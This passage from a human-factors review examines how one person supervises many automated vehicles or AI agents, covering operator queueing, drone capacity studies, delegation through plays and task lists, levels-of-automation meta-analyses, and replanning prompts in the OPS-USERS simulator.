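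The same queue forms when one person runs several AI agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 28.6% of users inside OpenAI had five or more of its Codex agents working at once at some point in one week of June 2026, though simultaneous use was minimal outside the company. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment and wait for the same person to answer a question. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

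Unlike a broken-down vehicle, an agent can sometimes remove its own need for help by searching old records for the answer. In their model, the answer is in the records with probability *p*, and a single search finds it, if it is there, with probability *α*. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second and 14% on the third. At some point, asking becomes the better choice. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because it can continue that work while the person answers. More independent work can therefore increase the demand on the person, whereas in the fan-out formula a longer period of independent work always reduces it.

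Wang, Liu and Wang also prove that no rule based on each agent's situation alone can be optimal, because every question delays the others. Their scheduling rule, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another, came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average in 864 simulated cases. It cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. But the model assigns a fixed cost to each interruption and each answer, and assumes answers are correct. It therefore leaves out the time a person needs to recall what an agent was doing and any time spent checking agents that have asked nothing.

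### Simulating operators and vehicles together

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, replaced average times with patterns taken from recorded missions. Their simulation has four inputs:

- how a vehicle's state changes while the operator is helping it
- how its state changes while the operator is neglecting it
- how long the operator takes between finishing with one vehicle and starting on another
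- which vehicle the operator then chooses, given the state of the whole team

The program draws a switching time from the records, lets all the vehicles continue for that long, picks a vehicle for the simulated operator to help, and plays out a recorded interaction. It repeats these steps until the mission ends, then outputs the team's performance, so a designer can see the effect of adding a vehicle or changing its software.

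The data came from 64 people, who each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles. Each team had eight minutes to fetch objects from a building before it blew up. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles still inside at the end. In the basic version, the operator chose every destination and helped each vehicle pick up its object by finding a US city on a map, a stand-in for interpreting camera images. People lost more vehicles with larger teams. They also collected more objects, but only up to six vehicles.

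Crandall and colleagues built the model from data on the 16 people who used the basic version. It reproduced almost exactly the number of objects these people collected and slightly overestimated how many vehicles large teams lost. The researchers then used it to predict the results of three upgrades, each of which another 16 people tried.

The first upgrade highlighted two likely cities on the map and saved about five seconds per search. All predictions for it fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the observed results. In the second, an idle vehicle chose its own destination, usually the nearest unclaimed object or exit, and set off after 15 seconds unless the operator overruled it. The model predicted the number of objects collected reasonably well. It also predicted that this upgrade would reduce losses in small teams, but the observed losses were higher, and the prediction for two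 vehicles fell outside the confidence interval. With both upgrades together, the model predicted too many objects collected and too few losses at every team size, though only one of those predictions fell outside its interval.

With 16 people per condition, the intervals are wide, so even a fairly inaccurate prediction could fall inside one. The errors are still informative, because the model did worst where vehicles set some of their own sub-goals. Crandall and colleagues suggest that operators may have trusted the vehicles too much, but they had no evidence for this. Another possible cause is that, to predict the second upgrade, the researchers changed only the vehicles' behaviour during neglect and assumed that operators would switch between vehicles and choose among them as before. If delegating sub-goals also changes how people watch the vehicles, the model will miss that change.

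### The 70% threshold and what it leaves out

A common rule in this field is that an operator's performance declines markedly once utilisation passes 70%. Cummings and Mitchell attribute it to several studies, including a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain on people supervising cruise missiles. Crandall and colleagues cite research on utilisation going back to Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload. In the queueing example above, the operator passes 70% between the eighth and ninth vehicles. The waits don't change abruptly at that point, so the threshold is based on observations of people rather than queueing arithmetic.

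Low utilisation can also be a problem. Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, describe performance as an inverted U-shaped function of workload, because underload reduces alertness and overload leaves too little time to process information. They distinguish task load, the amount of work to be done, from the workload a person feels, which also depends on experience, stress and fatigue. Two operators at 40% utilisation may therefore feel quite different workloads. Cummings and Mitchell also note that situation awareness can fall through boredom as well as overload. An operator who receives few alerts may be slow to notice an important one, which lengthens the lost-awareness wait even when the queue is empty.

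More seriously, measured utilisation usually leaves out time spent watching, even though Cummings and Mitchell's definition includes perceiving and thinking. Crandall and colleagues had a similar problem with switching time, which combines choosing the next vehicle with watching the team. To separate the two, they would have needed to know what the operator intended. Olsen and Goodrich note that an experimenter cannot easily tell whether a person is concentrating on a robot or daydreaming.

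Suppose an operator of scripted vehicles spends 30 minutes of each hour on commands and 10 minutes watching. After a switch to stated goals, commands take 12 minutes and watching takes 36. Utilisation measured from commands alone falls from 50% to 20%, while the total time spent on both tasks rises from 40 minutes to 48. A manager who applied the 70% rule to the measured figure would conclude that the operator could handle three and a half times as many vehicles. Comparisons of utilisation in the OPS-USERS simulations of uncrewed-vehicle teams could mislead in the same way if their operators had more to watch when the planner changed its plans more often.

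### Fifteen drones or three

In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues described a series of simulator studies with experienced military drone operators. They concluded that one operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones, but control the mission and payload (mainly the cameras) of no more than three.

In the health study, five operators watched readings from the drones' engines, communications and other systems. At first they compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone, and they could not imagine adding a sixth drone to their five. Porat and colleagues then had the software flag abnormal readings and show all the drones at once, and operators then noticed most faults within about five seconds. With a single status icon per drone on the map and an alert for leaving the route,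 they managed 15 to 17 drones. With an earlier version of the display, operators had felt they were losing control when the seventeenth drone was added.

The last version added graphs of each reading over time. With these, operators found the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But they could supervise only about ten drones, because diagnosis took more of their attention. Even in health monitoring, capacity fell by about a third when operators had to diagnose faults as well as notice them.

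In a study of mission control, ten operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Three completed the four-minute scenarios with some success, and the other seven gave up. A later study used a simpler task, watching one building, and gave the single operator tools such as automatic camera patterns. One person could then handle three drones and missed 3% of the vehicles leaving the building, compared with 1% for a team of three. With four drones, single operators felt lost and some ignored one of the video feeds.

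*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) offers a way to explain the gap by describing drone control as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and payload. Health monitoring runs alongside all three but needs a person only now and then. Engine temperature, for example, has a normal range, so software can check it and alert the operator when it falls outside that range. But the operator has to judge whether a car leaving a building is suspicious, and has to be looking at the right video feed when it leaves. In fan-out terms, health monitoring combines a long neglect time with a short interaction time, while a drone guarding a door has almost no neglect time.

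The same distinction helps explain other capacity figures. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues review estimates of twelve cruise missiles, eight search munitions and five combat aircraft per operator. The two highest estimates come from systems in which automation handled flight and navigation and people intervened only on high-level goals. Cummings and colleagues caution that the studies are difficult to compare directly because they define control differently and use different amounts of automation.

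For the same reason, three is not a general limit on supervising goal-driven vehicles. The operators in Porat and colleagues' studies had little automated help with the mission itself. A planner that divided up the search and pointed the cameras would do much of that work for them, but they would then have to judge whether its choices still served the mission. That task is more like finding the source of a fault than noticing a red icon, so the figure of 15 is a poor guide to how many such vehicles one person could supervise.

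## Experiments on delegating goals instead of steps

Cummings, Bertuccelli, Macbeth and Surana (2014) used a simulation to compare two ways for one person to run a group of uncrewed vehicles. In vehicle-based control, the operator assigns each task to a particular vehicle, while in task-based control the operator lists the tasks and the vehicles use a planner to divide them up. Task-based control gave better overall performance and held up better as the workload rose.

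### A task list for the whole group

A small version of the sea search shows how much planning a task list can save. Six areas can be searched in 720 orders, and each order can be split into routes for three vehicles in 28 ways, which makes 20,160 possible plans. Under vehicle-based control, the operator has to find a reasonable plan without comparing them all, and then find another if a vehicle drops out. The task list has six entries and stays the same if a vehicle drops out. With a task list, the operator's load depends more on how many tasks the team generates than on how many vehicles it has. In related simulations of teams that shared out their own tasks, doubling the task load raised operators' workload by only about half.

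Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, describe the task-based version of the simulator, called RESCHU. Vehicles travel to a series of locations, and at each one the operator searches a camera image for a specified object. Hazard areas appear and disappear at random and damage any vehicle that enters them. The operator can only choose a low, medium or high tolerance for damage, ask for a new plan, and decide whether to accept it after seeing the new arrival times. The software decides how each vehicle responds to the chosen tolerance, and the operator cannot draw a route around a hazard.

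Peters and colleagues also recorded where people looked during ten-minute missions. They obtained complete data from only two men, a newcomer with four vehicles and an experienced user with eight. The newcomer spent roughly three-quarters of the mission searching images, and the experienced user about 70%. The newcomer directed 4.2% of his gaze at the vehicle map during those searches and 50.9% between them. For the experienced user, the figures were 1.0% and 43.9%. Neither man looked often at the panel for changing the plan.

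Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and the one with more vehicles also had more practice. Still, gaze records include passive watching, which utilisation leaves out. Here they suggest that the operator attended to the vehicles mainly when the cameras did not require attention. If a vehicle had changed its route during a search, the operator would probably have learned of it afterwards.

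The simulator also allows little conflict between the operator's goals and the planner's objectives. Participants in the eye-tracking study had to find as many targets as possible and avoid damage, and the one setting they controlled dealt with damage. Task-based control may therefore have a smaller advantage when the planner weighs fuel in a way the operator does not know about, as in the sea search. Cummings and colleagues recommended a flexible system that lets operators concentrate on the main goal but take lower-level control when they need it.

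*GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of several types. The operator's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold, so the studies show that one person can supervise that many robots for a time, but not that they can do so comfortably.

### Waypoints, plays or both

In RoboFlag, introduced earlier as a test of delegation theory, a person directs a team of simulated robots trying to capture the flag of an equally large team. Parasuraman and colleagues (2005), in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision*, ran three experiments with teams of up to eight robots. Operators specified steps by setting waypoints, delegated goals by calling automated plays, or did both through a simple form of Playbook.

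In the first experiment, operators could not predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend. Having plays available raised the share of missions they won and shortened the missions. In the second experiment, operators did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they rated their workload slightly higher.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Some allowed only waypoints or only plays, and others let the operator choose. The interfaces also differed in whether an order went to one robot, to all of them or to a group the operator selected. The flexible interfaces gave the best performance with four robots, but their advantage disappeared with eight robots.

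A likely reason is that flexibility adds decisions. With the most flexible interface, the operator had to choose between a waypoint, a play and a more comprehensive "super-play", then decide how many robots should carry it out, before giving the order. Workload with this interface was high, especially with eight robots. An operator may have time to pick the right level of detail for each order when controlling four robots, but may be better off with a single method when controlling eight.

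The researchers also simulated operators' workload, running 1,000 trials for each interface and team size. The results largely matched people's ratings, including lower workload with plays. However, the researchers had assumed that operators would need to step in half as often with plays as with waypoints. For orders to a whole team of four, they set the chance of intervention at 7.5% with plays and 15% with waypoints, and they doubled both for a team of eight. The simulation is therefore not separate evidence that plays reduce the need to intervene.

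The model underestimated workload for some interfaces in which every order went to the whole team, and the researchers suspected that people had to step in more often than the model assumed. A single order to eight robots is quick to give, but if it suits only six of them, the operator has to step in for the other two.

### When no play fits

Research for the US Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate applied plays to uncrewed aircraft. The MUSIM simulation study compared three levels of delegation, and plays helped in the situations designers had customised them for. This was a favourable test, because the designers knew what the operators would face. Three further experiments examined what the researchers called non-optimal play environments, where the operator had either no play for the behaviour needed or only a poorly fitting one.

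The researchers considered several possible drawbacks of plays. Operators might call a familiar play without checking whether it suited the situation, or expect it to work because it had worked before. They might also get too little practice at controlling the aircraft by hand to do it when necessary. All of these problems would make plays look better in a short trial with well-chosen plays than in regular use.

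How often a play has to fit before it saves time depends mostly on how quickly the operator notices a bad fit. Suppose that a play takes 20 seconds to call and doing the same job by hand takes 80. If the play does not fit, the operator spends 20 seconds calling it, some time *d* noticing the problem, and then 80 seconds doing the job by hand. With *f* as the share of occasions on which the play fits, plays save time on average if

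20*f* + (100 + *d*)(1 − *f*) < 80

If the operator notices a bad fit within a minute, the play has to fit at least 57% of the time, and if noticing takes three minutes, it has to fit at least 77% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why an experiment on ill-fitting plays has to measure how long the operator takes to step in as well as the final score.

A planner that works from stated goals is not limited to a fixed set of plays, but it always produces a plan, so a poorly suited one is harder to notice.

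### Four levels of schedule support

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell report an experiment in which giving operators more help made their performance worse. The experiment involved twelve people and four combat aircraft, and it supplied the waiting times in the previous section. A tasking order fixed the targets, routes and deadlines in advance. The operator monitored the aircraft as they carried out this plan and repaired it when something changed. The experiment therefore tested help with the steps of a plan, and it serves as a comparison for systems that take over the planning.

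The schedule display came in four versions.

| Version | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets, deadlines and expected actions | The operator |
| Passive | The same information as a colour-coded timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and suggested changes | The operator |
| Super-active | The timeline, with up to 30 seconds' warning of each weapon action | The software, unless the operator vetoed it |

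The participants were students and military personnel aged 20 to 42, chosen for experience with drones, the military or flying. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions with 19 targets. One session had 7 unexpected changes, such as a new threat area or a cancelled target, and the other had 13, some within a minute of each other. Operators could score up to 1,000 points. They earned points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage, and lost points for hitting the wrong targets, flying through threats or returning late.

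All four versions worked about equally well when there were few changes. With many changes, scores fell, and people using the active version did worst. That version was meant to prevent overload by highlighting periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and suggesting a deadline to move. Moving a deadline required permission, which was almost certain to be granted 15 minutes ahead but impossible to get at the last moment.

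The predictions were fairly reliable for the next five minutes and much less so for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but the display showed them all the same way. Under pressure, operators treated them as equally likely. They tried to smooth out the whole schedule, averaging 27 delay requests in the busy session, while other tasks with the aircraft needed their attention. Accepting a suggestion could also create a new conflict later, because the software processed each conflict separately and did not account for which target mattered more to the mission.

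The software had thus given the operator an extra task. A planner given the priorities among targets might have set the whole schedule itself, leaving the operator one plan to judge instead of a stream of suggestions. Cummings and Mitchell's result shows that a forecast of trouble can take more attention than it saves, but it should not count as evidence against planners of that kind, which they did not test.

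Ruff and colleagues had found almost the reverse in 2002. In their simulation, also with up to four aircraft, people did best when the automation proposed actions and waited for consent. Cummings and Mitchell point out that those experiments applied a single level of automation to flying, navigation and mission management together, whereas their own varied only mission management. The details of the display also matter, because only the active version led people to neglect the present, even though the passive version had the same timeline and left the same actions to the operator.

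### Workload and awareness with the most automated version

People with the super-active version did well but did not gain spare attention. Mitchell and colleagues, in their technical report on the same experiment, measured spare capacity by how quickly operators answered questions in a chat window. Over both sessions, super-active operators were no quicker than manual ones, although the software did all their arming and firing. Users of the passive and active versions answered faster than manual users. Workload ratings rose with the number of changes but did not differ between versions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that super-active operators needed more mental effort to keep track of actions they were not taking themselves.

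This is the expected result if delegation makes operators watch the work instead of doing it. But super-active operators also had to decide on each veto within 30 seconds, which may have delayed their answers.

As noted in the first section, the same version produced the best scores for perceiving and comprehending the situation. This finding is weaker than it looks because the two accounts of the experiment differ on where the scores came from. The journal article attributes them to answers in the chat window. According to the technical report, the researchers dropped those answers because they disagreed with an observer's ratings, and used the ratings instead. The statistical results in the two accounts are identical.

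The observer rated perception and comprehension by how often an aircraft took repeated hits in a threat area without the operator responding, and by how long aircraft waited at targets because the operator had lost track. An aircraft that fires by itself rarely waits for a forgotten command, so super-active operators could get a better awareness score without knowing any more about what was going on.

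A similar problem affects the link between awareness and performance. Longer waits caused by lost awareness correlated very strongly with lower scores (−0.89), while queue waits correlated less (−0.59) and waits during interaction only weakly (−0.26). But a missed target both lowered the score and added to the recorded waiting time, so some of that correlation comes from how the researchers counted waiting time.

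Wrongly destroyed targets are a more direct sign. Sometimes a chat message, announced by a sound, removed a target from the order. Each operator nominally had three chances to hit a removed target in the busy session and two in the quiet one. Together, the operators hit seven out of at most 36 in the busy session and one out of at most 24 in the quiet one.

Cummings and Mitchell attribute the errors with the super-active version to automation bias, meaning that people let the computer act without checking. That may be right, but people using the manual version, who pressed the button themselves, also made more of these errors than people using the passive and active versions. Being too busy to read the message would explain the manual errors at least as well. The differences between versions were far from statistically significant.

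Overloaded operators also differed in how they coped. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent an aircraft through a threat area. Leaving some vehicles alone worked better here, and it should work better still if the unattended vehicles can set their own sub-goals.

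With three people per version, all comparisons between versions are tentative. Even if everyone in one group outscores everyone in another, a two-sided rank test, which makes no assumption about how scores are distributed, gives *p* = 0.10. Mitchell and colleagues used tests with stronger assumptions and found that the active version did worse than the super-active one in the busy session (*p* = 0.032). They did not find that the super-active version beat the manual or passive one. The evidence for an effect of tempo is stronger because each person experienced both sessions.

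### Taking over after a failure

Unlike these experiments, a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris required operators to take over the whole job when the automation stopped. It is one of the best-known experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying rules. The five levels of control ranged from working unaided, through systems that advised or needed consent, to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

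After the automation failed, people who had been using it took longer to decide than people who had worked unaided. Full automation also lowered their comprehension of the situation, though not their perception of its elements. Comprehension fell less at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the shift from working out a choice to passively receiving one.

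This supports part of Bainbridge's argument, that operators build their picture of a process by making decisions about it. It also suggests that an operator can see every vehicle's position and still lose track of what those positions mean. In the sea search, the operator would see vehicle B heading east but take longer to work out which areas were still unsearched and which vehicle could still reach them.

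Taking over was simpler in the navigation task than it would be halfway through a planner's search, because each decision after the failure was much like the ones before it and the operator was returning to a familiar task. An operator who takes over from a planner mid-search inherits a partly completed plan that they did not make, so the experiment may understate the delay.

### The trade-off across 18 experiments

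Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to see whether this pattern is general. They called it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The idea is that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more at a given stage or also handled a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

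They then compared this ranking with the ranking of each result, using a measure called Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A value of +1 means that the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell every time.

| Result | Experiments | Average τ | *p* (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
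| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with poorer awareness and recovery. The evidence for better routine performance is much stronger than for the other results. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Awareness fell in five, did not change in four and rose in two.

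The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions, averaging +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that operators should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern. A planner that sets its own sub-goals goes well beyond that limit, since its main purpose is to choose actions.

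However, the figure of −0.90 is the average of just two results, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control. The two results agree, but they are limited evidence for a general rule about where automation becomes risky.

The method also discards a lot of information. Onnasch and colleagues counted a difference between two systems only if the original experiment had found it statistically significant. They then recorded its direction but not its size, because few of the experiments reported effect sizes. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment therefore enters the analysis as zero for both routine performance and awareness. The analysis omits the active version's poor results under pressure, which matter most to a designer of such a display.

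A consistent ranking also doesn't show how large the trade-off is. Most navies would accept a planner that finds twice as many targets if its operator needs ten seconds longer to take over. They might not accept one that finds 5% more targets if the operator needs five minutes longer, but both planners could produce the same values of τ.

### Does the trade-off hold in complex work?

David Kaber, a human factors engineer who had run some of the 18 experiments, later questioned how useful levels of automation are for design, partly because individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Wickens, one of Onnasch's co-authors, defended the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of it could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

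Jamieson and Skraaning went further than Kaber in their response, doubting that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from that.

Jamieson and Skraaning looked in realistic studies of plant control for a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. They did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the studies had shown no effect of the degree of automation, but had not properly tested for this trade-off, known as the lumberjack effect. The disagreement is partly about what such a test requires. The effect concerns people who have relied on automation and then have to work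 without it, so finding no trade-off is weak evidence against it if the levels of automation hardly change what operators do, or if operators never have to take over.

But if the effect appears only when a single automated function performs most of the task and then fails completely, as this defence implies, it will be rare in a control room, where a crew shares the work and has alarms and written procedures. The model could then predict laboratory results correctly and still be a poor guide for a plant. The sea search is somewhere between the two. Its operator may work alone, as people in the laboratory do, but the mission has many interacting parts and no single moment at which the planner has clearly failed.

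Task complexity can also reverse the results within one experiment. *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021) compared a robot that navigated by itself with one that people steered with assistance. In the simple task, self-navigation gave better performance but steering seemed to give people better awareness, much as the trade-off predicts. In the complex task, steering gave better performance, partly because the self-navigating robot failed more often in that task. Self-navigation gave better awareness, apparently because people were freer to spot obstacles.

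Newer meta-analyses come mostly from driving, and they suggest that what people do with the attention they save matters. *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Highly Automated Driving* (2014) found that drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware than in manual driving, both with cruise control that adapts to traffic and in cars that do most of the driving. Drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road, whereas a highly automated car leaves them free to look elsewhere. These findings suggest that automation may not lower awareness by itself, and that much depends on whether people have a reason to keep watching.

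A decade later, studies still disagreed about how partial automation affects drivers' workload. Some had found that it left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, and others that workload was about the same as in manual driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a new meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, because of this disagreement.

Driving is an imperfect guide to supervising a planner. A driver who looks up can usually see at once whether the car is in its lane, but an operator who looks back at the sea search after five minutes has to work out why the vehicles have moved before they can tell whether anything is wrong. Time spent on another task may therefore impair this operator's supervision more than a driver's.

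### Short simulations and student participants

Simulations are good at isolating causes. Cummings and Mitchell could give every operator the same aircraft and targets and change only the schedule display, which no navy could do during a real operation. Operators could also destroy the wrong target without harming anyone. Highlighting busy periods was a small change to the display that appears to have made a large difference, which gives designers a good reason to test that feature before using it.

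The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. Cummings and Mitchell's simulation ran about four times faster than real time, fitting a strike of several hours into 30 minutes, with changes roughly every three minutes. The experiment could therefore reveal overload, but not the hours of quiet in which a real supervisor's attention may drift. Experiments on complacency (see the section on noticing errors) face the same problem, because real automation may fail too rarely for a failure to occur during a session.

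Short experiments also miss the effects of long-term use. Two hours of training is not enough to learn how a planner behaves in unusual situations, so newcomers may check it too much or too little. Operators with months of experience should predict it better, which would make delegation more attractive than the experiments suggest. But their manual skills would also decay over those months, as Bainbridge warned.

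Fourteen of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined used students as participants. The trade-off did not differ noticeably in the other four, but only three of those used experts. Professionals know the work better than students do, including which odd-looking events are harmless. They may also have firm views about how to do it. A naval officer may object to a search plan that a student would accept, so experiments with students probably underestimate disagreement over sub-goals.

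Repeating an experiment with professionals is one way to deal with this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings with data from formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Those experiments did not concern levels of automation, but the method would suit the comparison of task-based and vehicle-based control. Researchers could first use students to find out which features of a planner matter, then have a smaller number of experienced operators work with it for several weeks. During those weeks, researchers could also compare, as suggested earlier, planners whose built-in goals match the operators' own with planners whose goals do not.

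## Experiments on replanning and explanations during a mission

Each time a planner revises its plan, the operator has a new plan to judge. Researchers at MIT studied this with OPS-USERS, a simulator in which one person supervises four uncrewed vehicles searching for moving targets. The software could typically find a better plan every ten seconds, much faster than a person can review one. The experiments varied how often the software asked the operator to consider a new plan, and whether the operator could change the priorities used to make the plans.

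### How OPS-USERS divided the work

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a team of two unarmed drones, an armed drone and a surface vessel that had to find and track targets and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divided these tasks by auction. Each vehicle picked the tasks that would add most to the value of its plan and bid the value each task would add. The vehicles then compared bids and gave each task to the highest bidder. They repeated the bidding and comparison until no two vehicles claimed the same task.

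Suppose vehicles A and B are dividing two tasks, searching a bay and checking on a boat. The bay would add 8 points to A's plan and 5 to B's. Once a vehicle has the bay, the boat adds only 2 points for A or 1 for B, so A wins both tasks in the first round. Without the bay, though, B would gain 4 points from the boat, so it raises its bid and takes the boat in the second round. OPS-USERS could produce a plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second.

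The operator classified targets from sensor images, set each target's priority, approved weapon launches and added search tasks by clicking on the map, but could not give orders to a particular vehicle. When the software had a better plan, a button turned green and an alert sounded. The button opened a display that compared the current and proposed schedules by the area they would search and the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they included. The operator could drag in a task that the planner had left out and see whether the vehicles had room for it, then accept a schedule or keep the current one. The vehicles received new tasks only after the operator approved them, but could later swap tasks among themselves without approval.

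The operator's search tasks mattered because the vehicles planned their own searches only four waypoints ahead. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with distance. If a vehicle can leave each waypoint in eight directions, there are 4,096 paths of four waypoints and nearly 17 million of eight. With this limit, a vehicle could search nearby water thoroughly and never consider a promising bay farther away.

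To choose among the nearby paths, the software kept a map of the probability *p* that each cell held an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observed a fraction *f* of a cell, the software updated the probability to

*p*(new) = *p*(old) × (1 − *f*)

A cell's chance of holding a target would drop from 40% to 10% after a vehicle had seen three-quarters of it. The software also allowed for targets moving between cells, so an already searched area could become worth searching again.

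### What human guidance added

Each participant trained for about half an hour and then ran three ten-minute missions, with prompts to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The software held back any better plans it found between prompts. For comparison, one person ran 27 missions as a perfectly obedient operator, who opened every proposal immediately, accepted it unchanged and never added a search task.

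Participants in Cummings and colleagues' analysis changed about 30% of the proposed plans. They found between 20% and 50% more targets than the obedient operator at every prompt interval. They also covered up to 30% more area when prompted every 30 or 45 seconds, but not significantly more when prompted every 120 seconds. Because participants still found more targets at 120 seconds, Cummings and colleagues concluded that people were better at judging both where to look and when to return to an area.

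People did not improve the tracking or destruction of targets. The software already tracked targets 79% to 99% of the time, which left little to gain. Once the operator had classified a target as hostile, its destruction followed fixed rules, and the armed drone shadowed it until the order came. Mean utilisation was 44%, well below the 70% threshold, though this figure excluded time spent watching.

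The 50% gain comes from only nine of the 31 participants, those who followed the instruction to review plans when prompted. Cummings and colleagues excluded the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, because they performed worse. If those 22 had matched the obedient operator, the average gain across all 31 would have been at most about 15%. The article does not compare them with that operator, so the real average could be higher or lower.

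Using one person as the baseline is a smaller problem than it may seem, because an operator who accepts everything makes no planning decisions, and practice over 27 missions should have helped with the remaining tasks. A larger problem is that this person neither changed plans nor added search tasks, while the nine participants could do both, so the experiment cannot show which of the two led to the extra targets being found. If the vehicles' main weakness was their short planning distance, most of the gain may have come from the search tasks. An operator who accepted every plan and occasionally added a search task in a new area might then do nearly as well with less effort.

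The statistics also seem to treat the nine people as 27. The test for differences in utilisation between prompt intervals has 24 error degrees of freedom (a count of the independent information behind a result), which fits 27 people tested once each, whereas nine people tested three times each would give 16. Comparing each person with themselves would normally make a difference in workload easier to detect, so the non-significant result (*p* = 0.080) is weak evidence that prompt rate did not matter.

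### When prompts come too often

The wider analysis in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and poorer performance. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) adds that shorter fixed intervals between prompts raised utilisation.

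A ten-minute mission has 20 prompts if they appear every 30 seconds, but only five if they appear every 120 seconds. If each review takes eight seconds, the operator spends 27% of the mission on reviews in the first case and 7% in the second. Coding agents that pause to ask questions put a similar demand on their users.

According to Cummings and colleagues, operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative raised their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Operators who played video games tended to cooperate more with the planner, and those with negative attitudes to drones tended to perform worse. These findings are associations, so they don't show whether operators did badly because they ignored the planner or ignored it because they were already struggling.

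Some operators may have had good reason to ignore the planner. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), about 35% of participants were frustrated by it. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", and another described a clash between what they wanted the drones to do and what the algorithm decided. We would expect such complaints when operators have implicit goals that the planner lacks.

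Overload may also explain only part of why frequent replanning hurt performance. The obedient operator usually responded in under half a second and had nothing to decide, yet the vehicles in those missions covered less area when prompts came more often. Cummings and colleagues suggest that longer intervals left the vehicles more time to search because new tracking and attack tasks waited for the next replan. This explanation is tentative, since the overall effect of the interval on area was not statistically significant. If it is right, replanning too often can hurt performance even when the operator is not overloaded.

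A designer could require a new plan to offer a larger improvement before the software interrupts the operator. Outside the experiment's fixed schedule, OPS-USERS prompted the operator when a new plan scored at least 10% better than the current one. Cummings and colleagues point out that a planning algorithm will rank a plan as better for even a 1% gain, whereas its users may consider the two plans equally good. The 10% threshold also depends on the planner's scoring, so the software may still interrupt operators for an improvement they do not value.

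### Letting operators choose the pace

Clare, Maere and Cummings gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, and the option to turn prompts off. Each person ran three 15-minute missions, with the interval initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the other.

People used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions. They changed the setting in 21 of the 29 missions that started at 120 seconds, compared with 17 that started at 30 and 16 that started at 45. Clare and colleagues suggest that boredom made people unwilling to wait two minutes. The starting value also influenced the intervals people used. Averaged over the mission, the median interval was still 30 seconds for missions that started at 30 and 45 for those that started at 45, but it was 93 for those that started at 120.

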